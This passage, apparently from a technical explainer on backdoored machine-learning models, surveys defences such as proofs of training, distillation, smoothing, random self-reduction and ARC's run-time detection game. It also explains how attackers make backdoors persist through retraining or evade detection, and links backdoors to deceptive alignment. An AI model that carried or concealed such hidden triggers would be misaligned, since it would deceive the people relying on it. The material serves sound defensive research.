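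Choudhary and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for showing stealth only by evading particular detectors, which leaves open whether a better detector would succeed. They don't discuss the paper by Eggen and colleagues, which appeared in the same month, but the criticism also applies to its results on ResNet18 and vision transformers. It applies to Choudhary and colleagues' own experiments too, where the signals were too strong for the theorem to cover.

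Eggen and colleagues say that proving the conjecture would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has. The noise-based theorem would cover a working attack only if the trigger still succeeded with a signal hundreds of times weaker, or if someone could add enough noise to hide the present signal without spoiling the classifier.

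## Can a backdoor be removed without being found?

The bank doesn't need to know whether Snoogle planted a backdoor if it can make sure that any backdoor stops working. It can try to do this while Snoogle trains the model, after Snoogle delivers it, or each time the model makes a decision.

### Controlling the random numbers

Someone who runs a computation can use cryptography to prove that they ran it correctly, and checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the computation. If Snoogle had to supply such a proof for training, it couldn't attach a signature checker. It could still plant the random Fourier backdoor unless the proof also covered the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to cover them.

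The simplest approach is for the bank to supply the random numbers. With random Fourier features, it could draw the first layer of weights itself, send them to Snoogle, and check on delivery that they haven't changed, since training never alters that layer. This rules out the pancake distribution without any cryptography. It also works against the statistically undetectable backdoor of 2026, which requires Snoogle to choose its secret vector before drawing the matrix. The other layers would still need a proof, unless the bank trained them itself.

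Alternatively, Snoogle could generate the numbers and prove that it sampled them properly. To do so, it would have to compute them by a public rule from a value it couldn't choose, such as a lottery result announced after it had fixed the program and the data.

The last option is for several servers to toss coins jointly, using a type of protocol that Manuel Blum introduced in 1981. Each server picks a random string of bits and commits to it, which is like putting it in a sealed envelope. Once all have committed, they open the envelopes and add the strings modulo 2. If even one server is honest, the sum is random, whatever the others picked. A dishonest server can refuse to open its envelope to avoid an unfavorable result, so the protocol needs a rule for that case. Joint coin tossing suits a model that many banks will use, because none of them has to trust another bank to supply the random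 numbers.

In a deep network, the random numbers set the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Training then changes every weight, so the bank can't check the numbers by looking at the finished model and needs a proof covering the whole training run.

### What a proof of training costs

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model, because it runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness. The table lists the resources that some proofs of training reportedly need. The VeriML and zkDL figures come from *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the Kaizen figure from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and the last row from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025).

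| System | What it proves | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| VeriML | Training computation for a small network that reads handwritten digits | 16.7 s |
| zkDL | One update of a network with 10 million weights | Under 1 s |
| Kaizen | One training step of VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 min |
| Verifiable fine-tuning | One step that adjusts a small set of weights added to a language model | 16.8 s |

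VeriML's computation takes 1.5 seconds without a proof, and checking the proof takes 1.2 seconds, so a client would save very little time over repeating the work. At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 training steps would take 104 days.

The fine-tuning system is closer to practical use. Proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours, and a client could check the final proof, a 4.1-megabyte file, in 0.18 seconds. But the system proves only how the trainer adjusted the added weights, so a backdoor already in the language model would remain.

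Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model with current techniques. Their system instead lets the trainer prove what score the finished model gets on test texts. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the texts, so it can't tailor the model to them. Proving the score takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, counting only the operations that the prototype covers. But the auditor learns no more than she could by querying the model, so a model with a black-box undetectable backdoor would pass.

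An auditor could also repeat the training with the same data and random numbers and compare the results. She would need the data and enough hardware for a second training run, an expense the bank was trying to avoid.

### When the trainer is also the expert

All of this assumes the bank knows which program it wants Snoogle to run. A bank with no machine learning staff would leave that choice to Snoogle. Snoogle could then write a program that attaches a signature checker to the model, run it faithfully and validly prove that it did so, and the bank would still have a backdoored model.

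Someone the bank trusts could review the program and the data, but that person would need much of the expertise the bank hoped to buy. Goldwasser and colleagues call this case considerably harder and leave it to future work. Proofs of training are therefore much better at protecting clients who lack computing power than clients who lack expertise.

### Training the delivered model a little more

If the bank can't supervise the training, it can try to disrupt the backdoor afterwards. One obvious method is to train the model a little more on trusted data, in the hope of destroying the backdoor with much less computation than training from scratch would take.

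Extra training usually works by gradient descent. The gradient lists how quickly the loss (a measure of the model's error) changes as each weight changes on its own, and each training step uses it to move the weights in a direction that reduces the loss. If every entry of the gradient is zero, the weights don't move, and Goldwasser and colleagues call the network persistent. They prove that a trainer can turn any network of perceptrons into a persistent one that computes the same function but is about three times as large and one layer deeper.

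The construction places three identical copies of the network side by side and takes a majority vote. If $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the copies' outputs, each 0 or 1, the new output is 1 when

$$v_1+v_2+v_3\ge\tfrac32.$$

Changing one weight inside a copy can change at most that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. In the final vote, the copies always agree, so their sum is either 0 or 3, and any threshold between those values gives the same result. Each vote has a coefficient of 1, and any one of these could fall as low as $-\tfrac12$ without changing the result. Because a small change to any single weight doesn't affect the output, every entry of the gradient is zero, so gradient descent changes no weights and leaves the backdoor in place.

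This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because gradient descent can't train networks of perceptrons anyway. A perceptron's output is flat except where it jumps between 0 and 1, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere even without the three copies. The copies add protection against large changes to single weights.

The trick also doesn't transfer directly to ReLU networks, whose outputs vary continuously. The natural substitute for a majority vote is the median of the three outputs, which stays the same if one copy changes but moves if all three change together. When the outputs are tied, the software that computes gradients typically uses the gradient of one copy, so it would report a nonzero gradient.

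The theorem is stated for every loss, but its proof assumes that the loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. Many training programs also penalise large weights, which pulls every weight towards zero regardless of the outputs. If the penalty applied to the coefficients in the final vote but not to the threshold, the coefficients would eventually fall below $\tfrac12$ and the network would always output 0, which would remove the backdoor but also ruin the model.

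A bank would probably notice the construction anyway, because the file contains three identical copies of a network and extra training has no effect.

The signature backdoor persists in a more useful way that doesn't require copies. The checker outputs "invalid" for every input the bank can produce, so if it ends in a ReLU or a perceptron, that last unit stays at zero and passes no gradient back to the weights inside the checker. Snoogle's signatures would then still work however much the bank retrained the classifier on new data.

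### Noise, pruning and distillation

The persistence proof considers changes to one weight at a time, so it doesn't rule out defences that change many weights at once. Suppose the bank adds random noise to all the weights, and on some input each of the three copies independently gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The majority vote is then wrong 2.8% of the time. The vote reduces the effect of the noise, but enough noise can still change the network's behaviour.

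Adding noise to the weights is a poor way to disable a signature checker made of perceptrons. Multiplying a perceptron's weights and threshold by 1,000 doesn't change what it computes, so Snoogle can make the checker's weights too large for a fixed amount of noise to matter. The bank would have to scale the noise to the size of each weight, which might break the classifier before it broke the checker.

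The random Fourier backdoor is much more fragile. Goldwasser and colleagues left open how well it would survive further training, but a rough calculation suggests that a little noise in the weights would disable it. The key works by shifting every cosine by a whole number of turns plus a half. If the key has length 20 and the bank adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 to each first-layer weight, the errors in these shifts have a standard deviation of half a turn. The cosines before and after the shift are then almost unrelated, so the real key does no better than a fake one and changes about half of all decisions. For an ordinary input of length 1, the same noise moves the phases by only about 0.025 of a turn, which hardly affects the output. Snoogle can't avoid this by using a much shorter key, because the hardness proof requires a long one.

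The statistically undetectable backdoor is just as easy to disrupt. In the earlier example with a million inputs and 1,000 rows, suppose the bank adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every first-layer weight. Snoogle's key then changes that layer's output by about 630, no better than the column-by-column method anyone can use.

These calculations apply only to the two constructions with a frozen random layer. Eggen and colleagues got mixed results when they used noise and pruning on networks trained end to end.

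Pruning means deleting weights or units that contribute little. A simple signature checker is vulnerable to pruning because the unit that switches on for a valid signature stays idle on ordinary inputs. A bank could disable the backdoor without understanding it by deleting every unit that stays idle on the bank's own data. Snoogle could respond by mixing the checker's signals with the classifier's, so that no unit stays idle. No one has proved whether pruning could still remove the backdoor in that case.

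Distillation works better against the signature backdoor. The bank collects ordinary applications, labels them with the suspect model's outputs, and trains a new network on them. Without the signing key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored model $\tilde h$ and the underlying honest model $h$ disagree. The labels are therefore the same as $h$ would have given, except with negligible probability, so Snoogle's signatures have no effect on the new network. The argument also covers the signature version of the obfuscated backdoor, because the bank's queries cannot trigger its branch either.

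The bank must keep its customers' old applications out of the training data, or accept that a few might carry signatures and have the wrong labels. The guarantee also doesn't help if Snoogle tampered with $h$ itself, for instance by making it unfair to people from one small town. And the bank has to train a network, but it doesn't need labelled data because the suspect model supplies the labels.

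### Averaging over noisy inputs

The bank can also leave the model alone and change how it uses it. In smoothing, it adds random noise to an application many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the answers. For a model $h$ whose outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, the smoothed model is

$$\bar h(x)=\mathbb E\bigl[h(x+t)\bigr],$$

where each coordinate of the noise $t$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. About 1,000 queries estimate this average to within 0.1 with a probability of nearly 99%.

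Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for any two inputs,

$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(y)|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|.$$

If two inputs are close together compared with $\sigma$, their noisy copies overlap so much that the model's average outputs on them must be similar. This holds for any model, even one Snoogle built maliciously. The published proof drops a term when it expands a square, but the theorem is true. The standard formula for the overlap of two bell curves gives a better constant, about 0.8 instead of $e\sqrt2\approx3.8$.

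Smoothing can make the model less accurate. If the correct answers change by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the inputs are spread uniformly over some region, smoothing adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ to the model's average error. This bound also requires the correct answer to fade to zero at the edge of the region, because the proof sets it to zero outside and applies the limit $L$ across the boundary. The bank doesn't have to rely on these assumptions, since it can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on its own data.

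Suppose inputs have $d=10^6$ coordinates and $L=d^{-3/4}$, the value Goldwasser and colleagues use in their example. With $\sigma=3.2$, smoothing adds at most 0.2 to the error, and with the better constant it guarantees that outputs differ by at most $\tfrac14$ for inputs at most 1 apart. A random Fourier key with 100 nonzero coordinates moves an input by 20. Extending the guarantee to that distance requires a $\sigma$ of about 64, which raises the bound on the added error to about 4. Outputs between $-1$ and $1$ can't differ by more than 2, so the theorem no longer limits the loss of accuracy.

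An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can design the backdoor to survive the noise. Noise easily destroys a signature in the lowest digits of an input, but Snoogle could store the signature with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that it is still readable after some digits change. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such a backdoor survives smoothing if it changes inputs by much more than the noise does.

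The random Fourier backdoor can survive noise of any size. Its key reverses the decision on nearly every input, including the noisy copies, so the average for the activated input is the negative of the original average. Heavy smoothing pushes both averages towards zero, as the theorem requires, but they keep opposite signs. If the bank approves applications with a positive average, the key still turns a refusal into an approval. The bank could leave applications undecided when the average is close to zero, but with heavy smoothing these would include many honest applications.

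Smoothing also fails if the attacker corrupts a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe a tax authority that buys a model for detecting fraudulent returns from a company that has secretly whitelisted certain people. The company can make the model approve a favoured person's return and everything close to it, so all the noisy copies get the wrong answer. When the data has many dimensions, such a neighbourhood contains a negligible share of ordinary returns, so the model's accuracy doesn't noticeably fall.

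### Asking about random inputs instead

To avoid corrupted neighbourhoods, the 2024 defence runs the suspect model on inputs that, taken alone, are each no more likely to be near the suspicious input than any other ordinary input. It then computes the answer for the suspicious input from the model's outputs. This requires a task in which the answer for one input can be computed from the answers for random inputs, a property called random self-reducibility.

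Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a program that adds and subtracts modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, a user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it to add the two results. With $n=10$, $x=3$, $y=5$ and $u=4$, the program should return 7, then 1, then 8. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so the most common result over many repetitions is almost certainly correct.

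A malicious programmer could defeat this version. In the last question, the program always has to add two numbers whose sum is $x+y$, so the programmer could make it fail on every pair that adds up to 8 and work correctly on all others. Only one input in $n$ would be wrong, but when $x+y$ is 8, repeating the procedure would never give the right answer. The method is secure only if every question to the suspect program looks like a random input and the user does the final step herself.

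### A linear example

Suppose the correct credit score is very nearly a linear function of the $n$ numbers in an application, and that applications are spread uniformly over a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). The bank wants the score for an application $x^*$, which may contain a trigger. It draws a random application $x$ and a second one, $x'$, on the same straight line from $x^*$. Along this line the correct score is a straight-line graph, so two points determine its value at $x^*$. If $r$ and $r'$ are the distances of $x$ and $x'$ from $x^*$, and $f$ is the suspect model, the estimate is

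$$(1-\lambda)f(x)+\lambda f(x'),\qquad \lambda=\frac{r}{r-r'}.$$

The bank repeats this with other random lines and takes the median. In the toy example below, the correct score is 3, but the backdoored model would return 9 if the bank queried it directly at $x^*$.

| $r$ | $r'$ | $f(x)$ | $f(x')$ | Estimate at $x^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.00 |
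| 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 9.0 | −14.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.24 | 2.95 |

On the fourth line the model gave a badly wrong score for $x'$, and on the last line it was off by 0.04. The median is still 3.

The bank has to choose $x'$ carefully. If it picked a point uniformly along the line, half of its choices would lie in the half nearer to $x^*$. In a 100-dimensional ball with $x^*$ at the centre, that inner half contains only one part in $2^{100}$ of the volume. Snoogle could corrupt all of it without affecting accuracy, and would then control half of the bank's second questions. The correct method picks the distance $r'$ with probability density

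$$\frac{n\,r'^{\,n-1}}{\ell^{\,n}},$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the line from $x^*$ to the edge of the region. This strongly favours distant points. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that $x'$ is then distributed exactly like an ordinary application, whatever $x^*$ is. Snoogle can't corrupt many of the bank's questions without making the model visibly inaccurate.

The theorem guarantees an answer within $\delta$ of the correct linear function for every $x^*$, with a negligible chance of failure. The number of queries doesn't depend on $n$, and the bank needs labelled data only to check the model's accuracy. The guarantee requires that, on at least 99% of applications, both the linear function and the suspect model are within $\delta/20n$ of the true score. With $n=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, the model has to be accurate to within 0.00005 on those applications.

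This strict requirement comes from geometry. In 100 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so $x$ and $x'$ are usually far from $x^*$ but close to each other. Extending a line through two such points back to $x^*$ multiplies any error by about $n$. Snoogle can even use small errors that depend on the distance from $x^*$ to decide where within $\pm\delta$ the answer falls.

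A second version of the defence limits this control. It assumes that the true scores are a linear function plus independent random noise, and it uses some labelled applications to estimate and subtract the bias Snoogle introduced. The answers are then correct on average for every $x^*$, though Snoogle can still make them more variable. Ignoring constants, the error grows by a factor of about $n^{0.9}$ instead of $n$, which is 63 instead of 100 when $n=100$.

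The method also extends to polynomials of degree $k$, using $k+1$ points on each line. The required accuracy becomes $\delta$ divided by roughly $(nk^2)^k$. With 100 inputs and degree 3, the divisor is about 700 million, again ignoring constants, and few real models would be that accurate.

### Rebuilding the whole model

The linear method cleans one answer at a time, which Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call local mitigation. They also give a global method that produces a complete clean model. The global method applies when the inputs are uniformly random lists of $n$ signs, each $+1$ or $-1$.

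Every function of such a list is a weighted sum of products of the signs. For example, the rule "approve if at least two of three conditions hold" is

$$\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3.$$

The method requires the correct rule to be close to a function whose nonzero weights all have size at least $\tau$, which here is $\tfrac12$, and the suspect model's average squared error to be at most $(\tau/6)^2$. Then no weight in the suspect model can differ from the correct one by more than $\tau/3$. In the example, a product that belongs in the rule has a weight of at least $\tfrac13$ in Snoogle's model, and one that doesn't belong has a weight of at most $\tfrac16$. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm efficiently finds the products with large weights by querying the model. The bank then discards Snoogle's weights and estimates new ones from its own labelled data.

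The bank takes only the list of products from Snoogle's model, and Snoogle can't change that list without making the model too inaccurate to qualify. The new model's distribution is therefore within a negligible total variation distance of one that doesn't depend on anything Snoogle did. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define security this way, so the new model can still make mistakes, but Snoogle had essentially no influence on them.

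The global method is useful when finding the right products is the hard part of learning. For decision trees of depth $\log_2 n$, no known polynomial-time method learns from random examples alone, but the defence runs in polynomial time. However, it requires the suspect model to be extremely accurate. With 1,000 input variables, $\tau$ is 0.002, and the model must be wrong on fewer than three inputs in 100 million. Confirming an error rate that low would take tens of millions of labelled examples, although the paper describes checking the model's accuracy as easy.

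### Why language tasks are not known to qualify

Both methods require some knowledge of the correct answers, as any such method must. If the correct label of every input were an independent coin toss, a model's answers on other inputs would reveal nothing about the correct label of $x^*$. Querying the model would then be no better than collecting labelled examples and training from scratch. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues treat the structure of the correct answers as their one security assumption. They think it is reasonable because nature determines the correct answers and Snoogle determines only the model.

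For a language model, the bank would need a way to turn a customer's letter into several other letters. Each would have to look like a random letter from the bank's post, unrelated to the original. The bank would also have to be able to work out the correct response to the original from the correct responses to all the new letters. This is possible for a few tasks that can be put into words, such as modular addition. Nobody knows how to do it for summarising a complaint or deciding whether a letter asks for a refund.

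Rewording the letter is not a substitute, because the reworded versions stay close to the original in meaning and a trainer could corrupt all of them together, just as it could corrupt the inputs near a tax return. The theorems also assume uniformly distributed inputs and a correct answer that is close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a sum of a few heavy products. Ordinary text is far from uniform, and no one has shown that the right response to a letter has any of these forms. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day protect real models.

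## When can a defender recognise the trigger at run time?

The bank could also leave Snoogle's model as it is and inspect each application as it arrives, passing anything suspicious to a human. This should be easier than auditing the model, because the bank judges one input at a time, and anyone using a trigger has to include it in the application. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. The paper came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that wants to know whether anyone could catch a model that behaves well only during training.

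A defender with unlimited computing time wins this game if the attacker must choose from a simple enough class of functions. An efficient defender wins if the functions are also easy to learn from examples. No efficient defender can win against every program of reasonable size, because the attacker can obfuscate its program.

### The game

Both players know the class $\mathcal F$, which might be all decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves. Each function in it gives every string of $n$ bits the label 0 or 1. The game has four steps:

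1. The attacker picks an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$ and a distribution $D$ over inputs.
2. A referee draws the trigger $x^*$ at random from $D$.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and picks a backdoored function $f^*$, also from $\mathcal F$. The two functions must disagree at $x^*$, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $D$.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either $f$ with a new random input from $D$, or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender accepts or rejects.

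The defender should accept the first pair and reject the second. If she receives a backdoored function that breaks the rule in step 3, she wins regardless of her answer. She can read the function's full description and draw more inputs from $D$, but the labels on those inputs come from the function she is testing, so she has no trusted labels to compare them with.

A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if the defender has a single strategy that wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy, whereas guessing wins with probability $1/2$.

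### Why the trigger has to be random

Suppose every function in the class approves one four-digit code and refuses the other 9,999. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing $f$, and the trigger was 4821, he could let $f$ approve 4821 and let $f^*$ approve some other random code, say 7390. The special case for the trigger would then be in the original function instead of the backdoored one, and the two functions would disagree on only two codes. The defender would receive either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the input 4821. Since 4821 is itself random, she would see a random approved code and an unrelated input in both cases, and could only guess which function she had.

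In the actual game, the attacker must choose $f$ before the referee draws the trigger. If $f$ approves only 4821 and the referee draws 7390, the backdoored function must approve 7390 to treat it differently from $f$. The defender can therefore reject any input that the function approves. With an honest function, this would cause a false alarm on only one in 10,000 inputs.

In the 2022 threat model, an auditor receives a model without any particular input and has to say whether it came from Train or Backdoor. The run-time game has no training procedure, and its attacker can choose any original function in the class. He needs only one trigger, whereas Snoogle wants a key that works on any application. But he can't choose the trigger, which is a random draw from $D$ and so looks like ordinary data. Snoogle writes the signature into a loan application, so the signed application is not a random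 draw, and the theorems about the run-time game don't directly cover signature backdoors.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows how hard it can be to search for a trigger without an input to start from. It considers triggers that are small patches of fixed pixels. An auditor checking a ReLU network for such a backdoor must determine whether some patch forces the target class on every image that carries it. The paper proves that this problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem of deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. This is a worst-case result and gives little information about typical networks. At run time the attacker supplies the patch, so the defender doesn't have to search for it.

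### Measuring how flexible a class is

Whether a defender with unlimited time can win depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters, meaning that the class contains a function for every possible labelling of the set.

Suppose a class of fraud alarms contains every rule that flags requested amounts between two limits, plus a rule that never flags anything. For any two amounts, the class has rules that flag both, neither, only the first, and only the second. With three amounts, such as 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, no rule flags the smallest and largest without also flagging the middle one, so the class has a VC dimension of 2. A class of lookup tables that store a separate answer for each of a million inputs has a VC dimension of a million.

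Suppose the original alarm never goes off, and the trigger is a request for 2,417. The attacker can choose a rule that flags only amounts between 2,416 and 2,418. The defender tests the function on a few hundred random amounts, sees no alarms, and concludes that a normal rule with this behaviour would never flag anything. The function flags 2,417, so she rejects the request.

With lookup tables, the attacker can change the entry for the trigger and leave the others unchanged. If the entries were random to begin with, the defender can't learn anything from the others about what this one should be.

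Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence for a class of VC dimension $d$ is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Their proof gives a strategy that fails with probability at most $15d\varepsilon$, and an attack that makes every strategy fail with probability at least $\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$, up to the 50% failure rate of guessing. The defender can therefore be nearly certain of winning only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the best strategy wins between 98.5% and 99.955% of the time.

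### Comparing with a freshly learned function

The defender wins by extending the method she used with the fraud alarm. She labels random inputs with the function she received, uses these examples to predict the label of the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the function's actual answer. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed in 1994 that $m-1$ labelled examples are enough to predict the label of a new random input with an error rate of at most $d/m$. This bound applies to the trigger because the referee draws it at random after the attacker has fixed $f$.

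The examples may include an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree, and its wrong label could mislead the prediction. More examples make the prediction more accurate but also make such an input more likely to appear. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$:

| Examples | Prediction error, at most | Chance of at least one changed label, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 500 | 2% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 18% |
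| 10,000 | 0.1% | 63% |

To deal with the changed labels, the defender repeats the procedure with new examples and takes a majority vote. Each set of examples has an independent chance of containing a changed label, so if this chance is below 20%, changed labels will almost never spoil half the votes. Voting is less useful against ordinary prediction errors, because some inputs may be hard to predict from any set of examples. The defender therefore uses about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples per vote, or 2,000 here, to keep the prediction error low, and relies on the vote to correct for changed labels.

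The paper also describes a defence that doesn't learn a new function from scratch. The defender draws a random function $h$ from the class with probability proportional to

$$P(h)\,e^{-m|h-f'|},$$

where $f'$ is the function she received, $|h-f'|$ is the fraction of inputs on which the two disagree, and $P$ is a starting distribution over the class. She rejects if $h$ and $f'$ disagree on the suspicious input. Replacing $f$ with $f^*$ changes the probability of drawing any particular $h$ by a factor of at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$, so a small change to the function can't have much influence on the draw. With a suitable $P$, this method's failure probability is larger than the voting method's only by a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues hope that an approximate version, which would add Gaussian noise to a network's weights, could be cheaper than repeated training.

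### Defenders with limited time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, but an efficient defender can instead use any efficient learning algorithm for the class. A class is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random examples labelled by any function in the class and, with high probability, return a rule that is almost always right. The algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs and for whatever error rate and failure probability the user sets.

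Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The defender learns a rule from each set of examples and takes a majority vote as before. Their proof uses 922 votes for a 99% chance of winning. It requires $\varepsilon$ to be below one over a polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$, so that each set can be large enough to learn from without including many changed labels.

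A defendable class of functions need not be efficiently learnable, at least in a model where every program can consult the same enormous table of random bits. Suppose each function in a class reads its answers from a different part of the table. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions from examples. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an $f^*$ close enough to $f$, and the defender wins by always accepting.

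The defender wins this example only because the rules leave the attacker no way to plant a trigger. In a second version, each function also has one input where it ignores the table and returns a stored answer. This lets the attacker plant a trigger, but the defender can detect it by checking whether her input is the special one. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the random table, which would give an example made of ordinary efficient programs.

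### Why general circuits can't be defended

If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, no efficient strategy can defend the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, which maps a secret key $K$ and an input to a bit. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that queries the function can distinguish its outputs from random bits.

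In a puncturable pseudorandom function, the owner of $K$ can also make a punctured key for any input $x^*$. The punctured key gives the right answer on every other input, but someone with only this key can't distinguish the answer at $x^*$ from a coin toss.

A standard construction uses a pseudorandom generator that stretches one seed into two. The generator splits $K$ into a left seed $s_0$ and a right seed $s_1$, then splits each of those, and so on. For three-bit inputs, this creates a tree with eight seeds at the bottom, and the answer for each input is one bit of its seed. To puncture the key at 101, the owner gives out only $s_0$, $s_{11}$ and $s_{100}$. These generate the bottom seeds for the other seven inputs, but the seed for 101 comes from $s_{10}$, which the owner keeps secret. For inputs of $n$ bits, the punctured key contains $n$ seeds.

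In the game, the attacker chooses uniformly random inputs and uses an obfuscated pseudorandom function as $f$. The proof compares three circuits, all padded to the same size and then obfuscated:

| Circuit | On inputs other than $x^*$ | At $x^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Uses the full key | Uses the full key |
| Intermediate | Uses the punctured key | Returns a stored copy of the correct bit |
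| Backdoored | Uses the punctured key | Returns the opposite bit |

The defender can't tell whether the input that comes with the original circuit is $x^*$ or another random input, because the attacker built that circuit before the referee drew $x^*$. The intermediate circuit computes the same function as the original, so iO hides the difference between them. The intermediate and backdoored circuits differ only in the stored bit. An efficient algorithm that has only the punctured key can't tell the correct bit from a random one, so it can't tell the correct bit from its opposite either. The defender's chance of winning is therefore at most negligibly better than one half, even though she has the whole circuit and the trigger.

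The attack depends on an original function whose answers look random, and a bank would have no use for such a classifier. If the defender can learn the original function from examples, the voting defence still works in this game however well the attacker has obfuscated the backdoored function, because the defence only needs to run that function on random inputs.

The defender would also win if she knew $K$, since she could compute the correct answer at $x^*$. ARC suggests studying versions of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation.

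### Decision trees

A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and branches left or right depending on its value, until it reaches a leaf that gives the label. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to run the tree once, count how many different bits it tested, and reject the input if there were too many.

Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender sets $\delta=0.01$. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. For a leaf at depth 17 or more, that probability is below 1 in 100,000, so the total probability of reaching leaves that deep is under 1%. The defender rejects every input that reaches one of these leaves, which rarely causes a false alarm on an ordinary input.

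The trigger is also a random input, so in the original tree it almost certainly reaches a leaf at depth 16 or less. Let $k$ be this depth and $k^*$ the trigger's depth in the backdoored tree. The two trees give different labels to every input that reaches both leaves, and these inputs make up at least $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of all inputs. The attacker must keep this share below $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is under $10^{-10}$, as the theorem requires for these numbers, then $k^*$ must be at least 18, and the defender rejects the trigger.

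An efficient learning defence for these trees already existed, because the defender can query the tree on inputs of her choice. The depth test is much faster and works by looking at how the tree reached its answer. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic. They suspect similar tests would work for other functions that are constant over large regions of inputs.

An obvious extension to logical formulas would be to run the formula and look for a gate that receives a combination of inputs it almost never sees. Thomas Read found a counterexample. With four input bits, let the original formula be $x_3x_4$, where multiplication means AND and $\vee$ means OR. The backdoored one is

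$$\bigl((x_1\vee x_2x_4)\,x_2\vee x_3x_4\bigr)\,x_3.$$

The two formulas disagree only on the input 1110. The backdoored formula can be written more simply as $x_1x_2x_3\vee x_3x_4$, whose first term is rarely true and would stand out in a longer version. In Read's form, every combination of inputs to each gate occurs at least one time in eight, however many bits the formula has. The defender would therefore have to rewrite the formula before looking for anything unusual.

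Nobody knows whether polynomial-size formulas are efficiently defendable. If they are, then so are networks of perceptrons with a fixed number of layers. This is because polynomial-size formulas can express the same functions as circuits of logarithmic depth, which can add up long lists of numbers, as perceptrons do.

### What the theorems leave open for trained networks

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters. For a network with a million weights, the guarantee of 99% confidence requires the two functions to disagree on fewer than one input in 1.5 billion. The defence would use more than a thousand votes, each needing about 300 million examples. ARC notes that learning usually works much better than VC bounds predict, and that a defence based on learning would benefit from this. But the theorem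 would then no longer guarantee the defence's reliability.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose the bank trains several new networks on the suspect model's answers and reviews every application on which their majority vote differs from the model's answer. If that happens for 2% of ordinary applications, and one application in a million contains a trigger, the bank would have to review about 20,000 harmless applications for every trigger. The game understates this problem because half of the defender's inputs are triggers.

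For language models, a different answer isn't even evidence of a problem, since two honest models will often word their replies differently. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, show that the difference between classification and generation matters in theory, though they study malicious inputs to an honestly trained model, not backdoors. For classification, a defender who can find the right answer can also detect an attack by comparing that answer with the model's. For generation, they construct a task where, under strong cryptographic assumptions, a defender can answer malicious inputs correctly but can't detect them. ARC's formulation of the problem avoids the difficulty by reading a model's output one bit at a time and perhaps ignoring differences in phrasing, but it doesn't explain how to ignore them.

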